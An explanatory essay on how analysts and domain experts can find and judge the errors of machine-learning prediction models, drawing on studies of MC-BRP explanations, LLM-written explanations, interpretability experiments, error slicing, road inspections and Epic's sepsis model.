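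*Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) introduces a method called Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP) to explain individual large errors. It produces a contrastive explanation, which shows why one thing happened instead of another, here a large error instead of an ordinary one. The analyst gets a table of input ranges that would have brought the model's prediction close to the actual sales.

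The researchers first tried LIME, which identifies the inputs that most influenced a prediction. It picked out much the same inputs for predictions with large errors as for the others. Advertising costs, for example, were among the five most important inputs almost equally often in both groups (18.8% and 18.7%). Such a list cannot show what was different about the bad forecasts, and trial users at the company who had only LIME's output could not make sense of questions about errors.

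### From one error to a table of ranges

Suppose a model predicted sales of €1,000,000 for a shop that sold only €700,000, so the error is +€300,000. (The shop and the model are invented.) The model uses two inputs and calculates, in euros,

predicted sales = 100 × staff hours + 20 × advertising spending.

The shop had 5,000 staff hours and spent €25,000 on advertising, and each contributed €500,000 to the prediction. Nobody could write down a real model so briefly, but MC-BRP only needs to run the model, not to see inside it. It works as follows:

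1. Decide which errors are large. The analyst takes the sizes of all errors in the test set and finds the quartiles: a quarter of the errors are smaller than Q₁ and three quarters are smaller than Q₃. An error is large if it exceeds Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁), a common rule for outliers. If Q₁ is €20,000 and Q₃ is €60,000, the threshold is €120,000, so this shop's error is large. All predictions with smaller errors count as reasonable.
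2. Select the inputs that mattered most to this prediction. The researchers used LIME to choose five. The invented model has only two.
3. Vary the inputs. For each one, the computer draws random values from the range that is normal among reasonable predictions, and puts each value into a copy of the shop's data without changing the other inputs. The researchers drew 10,000 values per input.
4. Run the model on every copy and keep those that give a reasonable prediction. Here, that means a prediction within €120,000 of the actual sales, or between €580,000 and €820,000. Copies with 800 to 3,200 staff hours meet this condition, as do copies with €4,000 to €16,000 of advertising.
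5. Summarise the copies that remain. The range for each input is the mean of the kept values plus or minus one standard deviation. If all values were equally likely to be drawn, the kept staff hours have a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 700.

The analyst then sees this table, in which the trend comes from the correlation between the input and the predictions:

| Input | This shop | Reasonable range | Trend |
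|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 5,000 | 1,300–2,700 | More hours, higher predicted sales |
| Advertising | €25,000 | €6,500–13,500 | More advertising, higher predicted sales |

(The example calculates each range only from copies in which that input changed, a detail the paper does not spell out.)

The table is easy to misread. With 3,000 staff hours, which is outside the range, the model would still have made a reasonable prediction of €800,000. Each range also applies only if the other input is left unchanged. Moving both inputs to the middle of their ranges would give a prediction of 100 × 2,000 + 20 × 10,000 = €400,000, which is €300,000 too low, an error as large as the original but in the opposite direction.

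Whether an error is "reasonable" also depends on the model. A poor model has larger error quartiles and therefore a higher threshold, so an error that counts as large for a good model may be reasonable for a poor one. An analyst who knows what size of error causes trouble for the company could use that as the threshold instead.

In the researchers' example, all five of the shop's inputs were above their ranges: contract hours (9,628, compared with a range of 4,140 to 6,565), advertising costs, number of transactions, headcount and floor area. These inputs probably rise and fall together, so the table may simply describe a very large shop. An analyst who notices this could suspect that the model predicts too much for the largest shops, but she would need the errors for other large shops to find out.

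### What the ranges leave unexplained

MC-BRP can explain an error only after the actual outcome is known, because step 4 compares each new prediction with the actual sales. The duty forecaster who must decide tonight whether to believe a forecast of −14 °C could not use it until she had read the thermometer at dawn.

The ranges also describe the model, not the cause of the poor sales. The method holds the actual sales at €700,000 while it varies the inputs, but a real shop that cut its staff from 5,000 hours to 2,000 would probably sell less, so the table is not advice on how to run the shop. If roadworks had kept customers away all month, the table would still list staff hours and advertising, because the model has no input for roadworks. The shop's manager would know the real reason, and the most useful response to the error might be to add road closures to the model's inputs.

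A mistake in the recorded sales would produce the same sort of table for an error that the model never made.

The method also assumes that large errors come from unusual inputs. Lucic and colleagues tested this by training a boosted-tree model with 45 inputs on the retailer's sales from 2010 to 2013, then running it on sales from 2014 and 2015. The model had an R² of 0.96, and about 4% of its predictions had large errors. All five of the most important inputs were outside their ranges in 48% of the predictions with large errors, but also in 24% of the reasonable ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 40 would have large errors, and about 19 of these would have all five inputs out of range. So would about 230 of the 960 reasonable predictions. Only about 8% of the predictions with this pattern would therefore have large errors. That is twice the overall rate, but far too low for an analyst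 to expect a large error whenever she sees the pattern, even if she could calculate the ranges in advance.

### Understanding the explanation and trusting the model

The researchers tried the method on 75 people. A little over half worked for the retailer, in roles such as data scientist, human resources strategist or senior executive, and the rest came from the University of Amsterdam. Everyone took a short tutorial and saw a scatterplot of predicted and actual sales and a pie chart of how often large errors occurred. Then 44 worked with MC-BRP tables, while the other 31 saw examples without an explanation.

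The people with tables answered three questions. In two of them, they saw a case's inputs and ranges and had to say whether the error would be large, and 84.1% answered correctly each time. The other question asked how to change the inputs to get a reasonable prediction, and 75.0% answered correctly. (The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures, 84.5% and 76.2%.)

These scores show that most people could read the table. Someone can answer the first kind of question by checking whether the values lie inside the ranges, without understanding the model or knowing anything about shops. The scores also have no comparison group, because trial users who weren't given the explanations had found the questions confusing. The researchers instead asked the other 31 people whether they had enough information to work out why an error was or wasn't large.

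Before and after these tasks, everyone rated four statements about the model. The two groups gave similar ratings at the start. Afterwards, the people who had seen the tables agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors. The groups did not differ significantly in whether they trusted the model, would support using it, or thought its outputs were mostly reasonable.

The two groups differed in how well people felt they understood. Part of this difference may come from the question the researchers asked the comparison group, which drew their attention to the information they lacked. The researchers also recruited this group later instead of assigning people to the two groups at random. The result held for the company's staff and, more strongly, for the university participants.

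Lucic and colleagues had hoped to learn something about why people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but their explanations had no effect on trust. That was a sensible response, because knowing why one forecast failed does not tell an analyst how often others will, and everyone had already seen the pie chart. It would be more worrying if an explanation of a large error had made people trust the model more. Among those who saw the tables, the university participants were more willing to support and trust the model than the retailer's staff, who might have had to work with it. Most of the staff were neutral about trusting it.

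### Explanations written by a language model

Many developers now use language models to turn explanations into prose, because a table of numbers takes some effort to read. These texts score well on plausibility and coherence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., 2026) tested whether they also help readers judge a forecast.

In this study, two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the texts and then judged them in place of human non-experts, making 2,730 judgements. The forecasts were of a French household's weekly electricity consumption, with 60 weeks in the test set. The texts described the output of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each input. They explained how the prediction model arrived at a forecast, whereas MC-BRP starts from a known error.

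The table shows how often the simulated readers were right. They always had the inputs and the SHAP values, so the comparison isolates the effect of the text.

| Task | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the error, in four categories | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in another experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
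| Estimate the size of the error after studying five past weeks, with or without texts | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from falsified inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. The only significant difference was the fall from 30 to 15% in the last row. For this task, the researchers had falsified the record of previous weeks, making consumption too low in the cold season and too high in the warm one. The forecasts were based on these false inputs, and the texts explained the forecasts as if nothing were wrong. The texts also made readers less likely to object to normal forecasts, so they seem to have made readers more accepting in general.

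The poor results on estimating errors are less informative. The error was between 5 and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that category would have been right 48% of the time, slightly more often than the simulated readers in any of these experiments. A text that restates SHAP values may also contain little information about the size of the error. Using LIME, a related method, Lucic and colleagues found that the important inputs hardly differ between good and bad forecasts.

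Lukassen and colleagues also conclude, on mixed evidence, that the texts inflate confidence. In the first experiment, adding the text raised average confidence from 3.81 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, which was not significant. In the second, the rise to 3.95 was significant. A text about a different week raised confidence almost as much, to 3.90, though this narrowly missed significance. If the effect is real, it may depend more on having a text than on its content.

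The study used simulated readers, so it can't show how people would respond to such texts, but it is a reason to test the texts on people before relying on them. The researchers suspect that fluent prose would mislead people even more, and they call for studies with human readers. An energy manager might do better than the simulated readers because she knows roughly what a household uses in January, but she might do no better if a clear, well-written explanation kept her from looking at the inputs. The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text.

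### When seeing inside the model makes its mistakes harder to notice

In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Lučić calls it somewhat contradictory to interpret a model's predictions while treating the model as a black box, but she accepts that an auditor, for example, may have no access to its internals. If a model is simple enough, its developer can show the user the whole calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined whether this helps people notice when the model is wrong. The participants were 3,800 online workers in the United States, whereas Lukassen and colleagues used no human participants.

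The participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with a model's help. Some saw its full formula, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model also appeared to use either two or eight inputs, but its predictions were the same in all versions. Any difference in the participants' answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

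Ten of the twelve apartments in the test were ordinary. The last two were chosen to make the model fail. One had two bathrooms but one bedroom, and the other, which the researchers made up, had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The model adds the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced both.

The version published in 2021 reports that people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 for the other groups. But seeing a formula, whether it had two inputs or eight, did not help people correct the model. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the groups that saw a formula gave average estimates of $1.38 to $1.48 million, closer to the model's inflated price than the $1.25 to $1.36 million from the groups that did not.

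This result also limits what we can conclude from the retail study. Lucic and colleagues tested understanding by showing people the ranges and asking them to predict whether the model would make a large error. The apartment experiment shows that people can become better at predicting a model's output but worse at noticing that the output is wrong.

The researchers ran three more experiments, each with new participants:

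| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people received a warning about the unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

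(The answers refer to the apartment with three bathrooms. Experiment 4 added a second such apartment, of only 350 square feet, with the same result.)

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. This would explain why the difference disappeared when people had already looked at each apartment on their own or received a warning. In the first two experiments, people may also have stayed close to their guess of the model's prediction, which was higher if they knew the formula. But the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where people did not make that guess, so the guess cannot be the whole explanation.

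On ordinary apartments, the effect was smaller and depended on the formula. In the first experiment, people without a model were off by $331,000 on average. People who saw the eight-input formula were off by $248,000, and the other groups with a model were off by $232,000 to $234,000. The eight-input group also did worst in the second experiment. The difference was significant both times, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People who saw the two-input formula did about as well as those who had a model but saw no formula, so a developer who tested only the two-input version on typical cases would have missed the problem.

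Experiments 2 and 4 count as replications, but the same team ran them with the same kind of task. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) describes a later experiment in which some people saw a model's decision logic. They did not necessarily choose the model more often, and the effect on their average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). The experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding, because average error does not show whether people noticed a large mistake.

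The participants were also not domain experts. An estate agent would probably find three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment strange even without a warning. But a busy expert can overlook things too, and the oddities that make a model fail are not always so obvious.

A model's internals can still help someone who has time to look for weaknesses. The researchers used the formula to design the apartments that the model would overprice, since they could see how much the model added for a bathroom. An expert deciding whether to adopt a model could study it the same way. For everyday use, the researchers suggest hiding the internals until the user asks for them, having people make their own estimate first, and warning them about unusual cases.

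Such a warning would be harder to produce in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers knew which apartments were odd and wrote the message themselves. An automatic detector would miss some unusual cases and flag many harmless ones, and users who received too many false warnings might start to ignore them.

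## Checks that experts run for themselves

When an expert sees only charts, tables and explanations that the developer prepared, the developer has decided which questions she can answer about the errors. If she can search the forecast record or run the model, she can investigate her own questions by regrouping the errors, entering test cases, using an algorithm to find subgroups where the model does poorly, or collecting failure reports from other users.

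### Regrouping the errors

A harbour master suspects that a wind model does badly when cold air flows down the valley behind the port, which happens with easterly winds in winter. He splits 400 past forecasts by season and by the wind direction the model predicted. (This example is invented, as are the others in this section that name no source.)

| Mean absolute error, in knots | Winter | Summer | Both seasons |
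|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly wind | 9.0 (20 days) | 3.0 (80 days) | 4.2 (100 days) |
| Other directions | 3.0 (80 days) | 3.0 (220 days) | 3.0 (300 days) |
| All directions | 4.2 (100 days) | 3.0 (300 days) | 3.3 (400 days) |

If he split the days only by direction or only by season, the errors in the worse half would look slightly larger than usual. Splitting them by both shows that the errors are three times as large as usual on 20 of the days.

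*Tempo* (2025) describes a system that lets data scientists and domain experts define subgroups by such rules, each combining one or more features. The experts may care more about false alarms than about errors in general, or about the cases that one model gets wrong and another gets right, so they can also choose what to compare. The duty forecaster could use such a comparison to list the nights when her old model was right and the new one was wrong.

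Regrouping works only with features in the record. Tempo's search method also needs the features sorted into categories, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a strong wind begins at 25 or 30 knots. Moving that boundary can make a fault appear or disappear.

### Entering test cases

A made-up case usually has no outcome to compare with the prediction, so the expert can't calculate an error. But she may still know how the prediction should change when she changes a detail of the case. For example, if she doubles a lorry's recorded overload and changes nothing else, a model that predicts violations should not lower the lorry's risk score.

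*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes Deblinder, a tool that includes this kind of test. In its example, a model detects whether people in photographs are wearing glasses. A developer who suspects that the model misses clear frames can take a photograph on which it failed, darken the frames and run the model again. If the model now detects the glasses, the suspicion becomes more plausible.

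Editing a model's input can produce cases that could never occur. A forecaster who raises the temperature in a weather model's input but leaves the pressure unchanged may get a strange forecast that has no bearing on real weather. Because she knows the field, she is more likely than a developer to notice that the combination is impossible.

An expert can make a test case with a known outcome by corrupting the input of a past case and keeping the recorded outcome. Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested 21 forecasting models this way on six data sets in *TS-Fault* (2026). They gave each model a history containing a fault, such as a sensor that drifted and affected other readings, and measured how well the model predicted the true future. They required each fault's settings to be quantities a domain expert would recognise, such as how long the fault lasts.

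Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust to the faults. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst when faults were added. However, the researchers placed each fault where it was likely to damage the forecast most, so the results reflect unusually damaging faults more than typical ones. The benchmark is automated and involved no expert users, but a harbour master could ask a similar question, such as what the model predicts if the wind gauge freezes six hours before a storm.

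### Letting an algorithm look for weak subgroups

An algorithm can test many more subgroups than an expert would think to try. For data in tables, it takes a list of past cases with their features and errors, and the user chooses the error measure. It tries combinations of features and returns rules, such as "easterly wind and winter", that describe subgroups with unusually large errors. Ten features with four categories each give 40 subgroups defined by one feature, 720 by two and 7,680 by three. Tempo uses an algorithm called Divisi, which searches approximately to save time. In the user study for *Divisi* (2025), the researchers asked participants to look for groups of airline customers for whom a model predicting dissatisfaction had above-average error.

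Photographs don't come with a list of features, so algorithms for images work differently. They take a trained model and a set of labelled images that developers did not use to train it. They convert each image into a string of numbers that represents its content, then group images that have similar content and on which the model often fails. These groups, called slices, have no names, so a person has to look at each one and say what its images have in common.

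Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people reach correct conclusions from slices. They used a model that detected objects in everyday photographs. They showed 15 participants a total of 40 slices from two leading algorithms, DOMINO and PLANESPOT, along with random sets of misclassified images for comparison. For each slice or random set, participants described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly, which produced 180 hypotheses.

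The researchers then looked for more images that matched each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was below its overall accuracy on the object by more than a set margin. Participants formed correct hypotheses more often with the two algorithms than with the random images, though the algorithms did not always help. Participants often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

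A participant's hypothesis could be wrong even when the images in a slice clearly belonged together, and the number of images that matched the participant's description had no significant association with whether it was correct. This can happen because a slice leaves out the model's successes. Suppose an algorithm returns 20 photographs of stop signs that a model missed, and 18 of them show snow. If the full collection has 180 snowy photographs and the model detected the sign in the other 162, it missed the sign in 10% of the snowy photographs, which may be no worse than its usual rate.

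*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the user a larger part in the search. She marks parts of images that show a suspect feature, such as grass, and the system calculates how strongly the model associates that feature with each label and how strongly the feature is linked to the model's mistakes. The researchers tested the system with a model that distinguished cats from dogs, whose training data they had skewed so that it would learn five misleading associations. The participants were 22 university students with experience of machine learning or statistics. Half used ESCAPE, and the others used a simple display of the images and a table of errors.

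| Association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simple display |
|---|---|---|
| Cage with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Person with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink object with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The researchers had planted the faults, so they knew which answers were right, which is an advantage over studies that ask only whether a tool is helpful. ESCAPE helped most with cages and grass, and almost nobody found the two weakest associations with either tool. The table counts only the planted associations that participants found. The two groups also explored 26 other ideas, such as the shape of the ears, but the table doesn't show how often they suspected a fault that was not there. The researchers also interviewed two people with expertise in predictive modelling, who used the system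 successfully. None of these participants needed specialised knowledge of the subject, because the task involved recognising familiar things such as a cat in a cage.

### Collecting failure reports

People who use a model every day see failures that are missing from any test set. A failure report is a short text in which a user describes how or why the model was wrong. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues recommend asking users how the model failed if the task is open-ended, such as captioning pictures, and why it failed if the task has a few fixed answers, because the error itself is then obvious.

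The researchers collected 163 reports about the glasses detector, which was more than 99% accurate overall. The reports came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rather than from users of a working system. The workers saw images that the model had already got wrong and suggested reasons. Ten AI practitioners, eight of them doctoral candidates and two software developers, then spent up to an hour each with Deblinder, which arranges the terms in the reports by meaning. Seven suspected that thin, clear or missing rims caused errors, five suspected dark lenses, and four suspected something covering the eyes.

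Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons why the reports prove little by themselves. The reports describe only failures, so they don't show how often the model succeeds in similar cases. If 40 out of 100 reports mention clear frames, but 40% of all people with glasses wear clear frames, the model does no worse on clear frames than on others. The suggested cause of the failures may also be wrong. The people with clear frames may all have worn their glasses low on the nose, and that position may have caused the errors.

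Deblinder lets a developer who suspects a weakness in the model search for new images that fit it and see how often the model fails on them. The researchers also retrained the model with 673 extra images, many of which showed clear glasses or covered faces. These improved the model more than 644 ordinary images did at almost every training set size, though the benefit shrank as the training set grew. The improvement is indirect evidence that the practitioners had found real weaknesses.

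The method suits models whose inputs and outputs people can understand at a glance. The practitioners thought it would generally not work for financial data or signals, where people have trouble spotting problems. In specialised fields, the reports would have to come from experts, such as radiologists looking at X-rays. Weather forecasters are particularly well placed to write reports because they soon learn the outcome. The forecast record would then supply the number of similar cases without a failure, which the reports lack.

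### How many suspicions are false

All four kinds of check can lead an expert to suspect a fault that does not exist, and the risk grows with every comparison she makes. Suppose she tests whether the model does worse on a subgroup than on other cases, using the usual 5% significance level. If there is no real difference, the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she tests 20 independent subgroups and none has a real fault, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

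An algorithm that tested all 8,440 subgroups in the earlier example at the same level would raise about 420 false alarms on average if the model were equally good everywhere. Tests on subgroups that share cases are not independent, so the 64% doesn't apply to them exactly, but the average number of false alarms stays the same.

Chance alone can make a model look seriously flawed in one subgroup. Suppose a model misses 20% of gales everywhere, and a record has 20 separate subgroups of 30 gales each. The chance that the model missed at least 11 of the 30 gales in a given subgroup is only 2.6%, but the chance that this happened in at least one of the 20 is about 40%. An expert who noticed that subgroup would see a miss rate of 37% or more and might well think of a reason for it.

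An expert who finds an apparent fault by searching should treat it as a suspicion and test it on cases that had no part in raising it. These can be later forecasts, or a part of the record that she set aside before she began to search. She should first write down the definition of the subgroup, the error measure and the size of difference that would count, and then make one comparison. If the fault is not real, the chance of another false alarm is again only 5%. Johnson and colleagues' study likewise checked each hypothesis on images other than those that had suggested it.

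The fresh sample must be large enough to confirm the suspicion if it is right. With another 30 gales, the expert would need 11 misses to confirm it at the 5% level. If the true miss rate were 37%, she would fail to do so about four times in ten. With 100 gales and the same miss rate, she would need 28 misses and would succeed about 97% of the time. Collecting that many cases of rare weather can take years, and the model may change in the meantime. She may then have to act on an unconfirmed suspicion, especially if a false alarm would do little harm and a missed gale would do a lot.

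If no fresh data are available, she can use a stricter test. She divides the 5% by the number of subgroups, here 20, and tests each subgroup at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but she will miss more of the real faults.

### Inspectors and a model's confident errors

Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues combined several of these checks in *Exploring the Role of Domain Experts in Characterizing and Mitigating Machine Learning*, a study with road inspectors in the Netherlands. The national transport inspectorate, ILT, had a model that estimated the risk that a commercial vehicle was breaking the law, for example by being overloaded. The researchers wanted to understand the errors the model had made with high confidence. Seven inspectors first discussed with four data scientists how they choose vehicles to stop. Four inspectors then reviewed possible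 data sources, and finally three examined individual cases.

*Characterization and Mitigation of High-Confidence Errors* (Hoogland, 2022) reports that the data scientists also spent a day with inspectors of dangerous goods, who look for the orange sign on the vehicle and did not need a risk score. The other inspectors named clues such as sagging vehicles, deformed tyres and trailers without a company name. Many of these were not in the data, but some had substitutes, such as measurements from automatic weighing points in the road. The inspectors pointed out that there were only ten such points, with little coverage in the north. They also suggested using speeding offences and the type of tachograph, the device that records driving times.

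These sessions and the data scientists' own analysis led to several changes:

- The model no longer predicted violations that concerned only dangerous goods.
- The data scientists removed the place, month and day of inspection, because these told the model more about where and when inspectors worked than about the vehicle.
- They added more data from the weighing points, including speeding.
- They gave missing values a distinct code. A company of unknown age had previously had the value 0, so it looked brand new, and the model treated young companies as risky.
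- They stopped counting company violations that dated from after the inspection, which the model could not have known about in real use.

In the last session, the three inspectors saw eight cases. Five were confident errors, though one of these had a score of only 0.516, barely enough to predict a violation. The inspectors judged each case before seeing the model's prediction, and agreed with the model on all eight. Hoogland and colleagues think this is good for trust, and argue that a vehicle that was in order on the day may still have been risky. But the inspectors also failed to recognise the errors. The model was trained on inspectors' own past work, so it may miss the same things they do, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Eight selected cases are too few to settle this, and Hoogland adds that the inspectors knew some of the vehicles and that the photographs may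 have influenced them.

Precision, the share of flagged vehicles that were in violation, fell from 56.8% for the first model to 52.1% for the last. But the base rate, the share of all vehicles in the data that were in violation, also fell, from 33.0% to 23.5%, because dangerous-goods violations no longer counted. To account for this, Hoogland divides precision by the base rate. This ratio rose from 1.72 for the first model to 2.22 for the last, an increase of about 29%.

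That correction is not enough to show that the model improved by 29%. Imagine a model that always flags 60% of the vehicles in violation and 20% of the others:

| Base rate | Precision | Precision divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33.0% | 59.6% | 1.81 |
| 23.5% | 48.0% | 2.04 |

Precision falls by almost 12 percentage points and the ratio rises by 13%, although the model is equally good at telling the two kinds of vehicle apart. Part of the reported gain could have arisen in the same way. The last model also predicted different violations from the first, which made its task easier or harder. For a fair comparison, the data scientists would have to test both models on the same vehicles and violations.

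The confident errors, which were the reason for the study, hardly changed. For the most confident fifth of errors, Hoogland's measure of average confidence was 0.704 at the beginning and 0.705 at the end.

### A hospital's own outcomes

An expert with excellent tools can still misjudge a model if the outcomes used to test it are unsuitable. Independent outcomes can help, as the history of one medical model shows. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals introduced it.

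Developers often describe such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, but three external studies gave a pooled value of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external results.

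The best-known of these tests was a 2021 study by Wong and others at the University of Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites its results for admitted patients. At the usual alert threshold, the model identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A hospital could not have learned this from the developer's AUROC, because it doesn't show how many alerts are false at the threshold the hospital uses.

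Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built with a different technique and adjusted to each hospital's past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
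|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to identify 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures were not too optimistic, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. But most alerts were still false, and the threshold that identified 60% of cases differed greatly between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have identified fewer cases. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

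The last row of the table shows how a developer can influence even an outside test. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet, because the scores were unreliable in that period. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The model identified 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases if those left out count as missed. The exclusion may be reasonable because doctors can often recognise sepsis in a patient who arrives very ill, but a hospital that wants to know how many cases the model will miss needs both figures.

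The result also depends on what counts as a prediction. The AUROCs in the table count each hospital visit as one prediction. When the researchers instead checked every score against whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2 to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct.

### Outcomes that the forecast changes

Suppose that a model predicts a flood, the authorities close a barrier and the town stays dry. The record then appears to show a false alarm, so the model looks less accurate the more floods people prevent. If the model gave 20 warnings, 12 floods were really on the way and the barrier prevented nine of them, the record shows three floods after 20 warnings. The false alarm ratio appears to be 85%, although only eight of the warnings (40%) were wrong.

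Medical predictions have the same problem. A doctor who treats an infection early because of an alert may prevent the organ damage that would have confirmed the alert. An alert can also help create the outcome it predicted, by leading a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. In the sepsis study, those two steps made an infection count as suspected, and a case required a suspected infection together with evidence of organ dysfunction.

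Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis rate stayed consistent with past rates after the hospitals introduced the new version. This suggests that the alerts did not change the number of recorded cases much, but the two effects could also have cancelled each other out. When the researchers compared the model with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, the AUROC was slightly lower, between 0.80 and 0.90. This comparison is useful for a hospital because an alert adds little after the doctor has begun treatment.

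Experts can reduce the distortion by choosing an outcome that the response to a warning does not affect. For the flood model, this could be the water level on the seaward side of the barrier. They can also run a model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone who might act on them. In the sepsis study, the hospitals ran the old version silently after switching to the new one, but the new version's alerts could still affect the outcomes used to judge both versions. If neither method is possible, the record should at least include what people did after each warning, so that an expert can separately examine the cases in which they acted.

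### Outcomes that nobody records

If a model decides which cases people examine, they may never learn about the cases it wrongly dismissed. Suppose inspectors use a model to choose which 100 of 1,000 lorries to inspect, and 50 of the 100 are in violation. Of the 900 lorries that drive on, another 90 are in violation. The inspectors' records correctly show that half of the flagged lorries were in violation, but they include none of the violations the model missed. The model found only 50 of the 140 lorries in violation, or 36%.

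ILT's data had this gap even before the inspectors used a model. It had outcomes only for vehicles that inspectors had stopped, many of which they had chosen based on experience. Hoogland found that the first model relied heavily on places where inspectors had found many violations, such as the area around Zwolle, and concluded that it was imitating their practice. If inspectors followed the model, they would find more violations in the same places and hardly any elsewhere, and a model trained on the new data would seem to confirm the old pattern. Regrouping the errors by region would not reveal the problem, because the data would include few vehicles from other regions.

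To find out what the model misses, inspectors have to examine a random sample of the vehicles it did not flag. If they stopped 90 of the 900 lorries and found nine violations, they could estimate that 10% of the 900, or 90 lorries, were in violation. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50 to 160. The inspectors would also find fewer violations that day than if they had followed the model, so the inspectorate has to decide in advance how much of their time to use for checking it.

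## Whether knowing a model's failures improves decisions

An expert can learn where a model fails by searching the forecast record and running her own checks. An invented example shows how much she could gain from this. An AI model is right 97.5% of the time in one group, which makes up 80% of all cases, but only 60% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. The expert is right 80% of the time in both groups.

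If the expert knows only the overall figures, her best policy is to always follow the model, which is right 90% of the time. If she can also recognise the weak cases, she can use her own judgement on those, where she is right 80% of the time, and follow the model on the rest, where it is right 97.5% of the time. The weak cases make up 20% of the total, so she will be right 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 94% of the time. Her errors fall from 10 to 6 in 100, although neither she nor the model has improved.

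The gain is the share of weak cases times the difference between her accuracy and the model's on those cases, here 0.2 × (80 − 60) = 4 percentage points. If she too were right on only 60% of the weak cases, she would gain nothing, however well she knew the model. She also has to recognise the weak cases. If she spotted only half of them, she would be right 92% of the time. If she overrode the model on a random fifth of all cases, she would be right 88% of the time, less often than the model alone.

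### Failure patterns that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of failure people can learn to recognise from experience. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each object. Players who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that supplied the right answer but earned them nothing. Accepting made money on average only if the assistant was right more than 80% of the time, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents).

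The researchers generated the right answers at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed. In one player's game, Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, was then surprised by failures on small blue ones, and later realised that colour did not matter.

Players earned more when the model's failures followed a simple rule, involving one combination of two features, such as red squares, rather than two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. Their earnings also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider.

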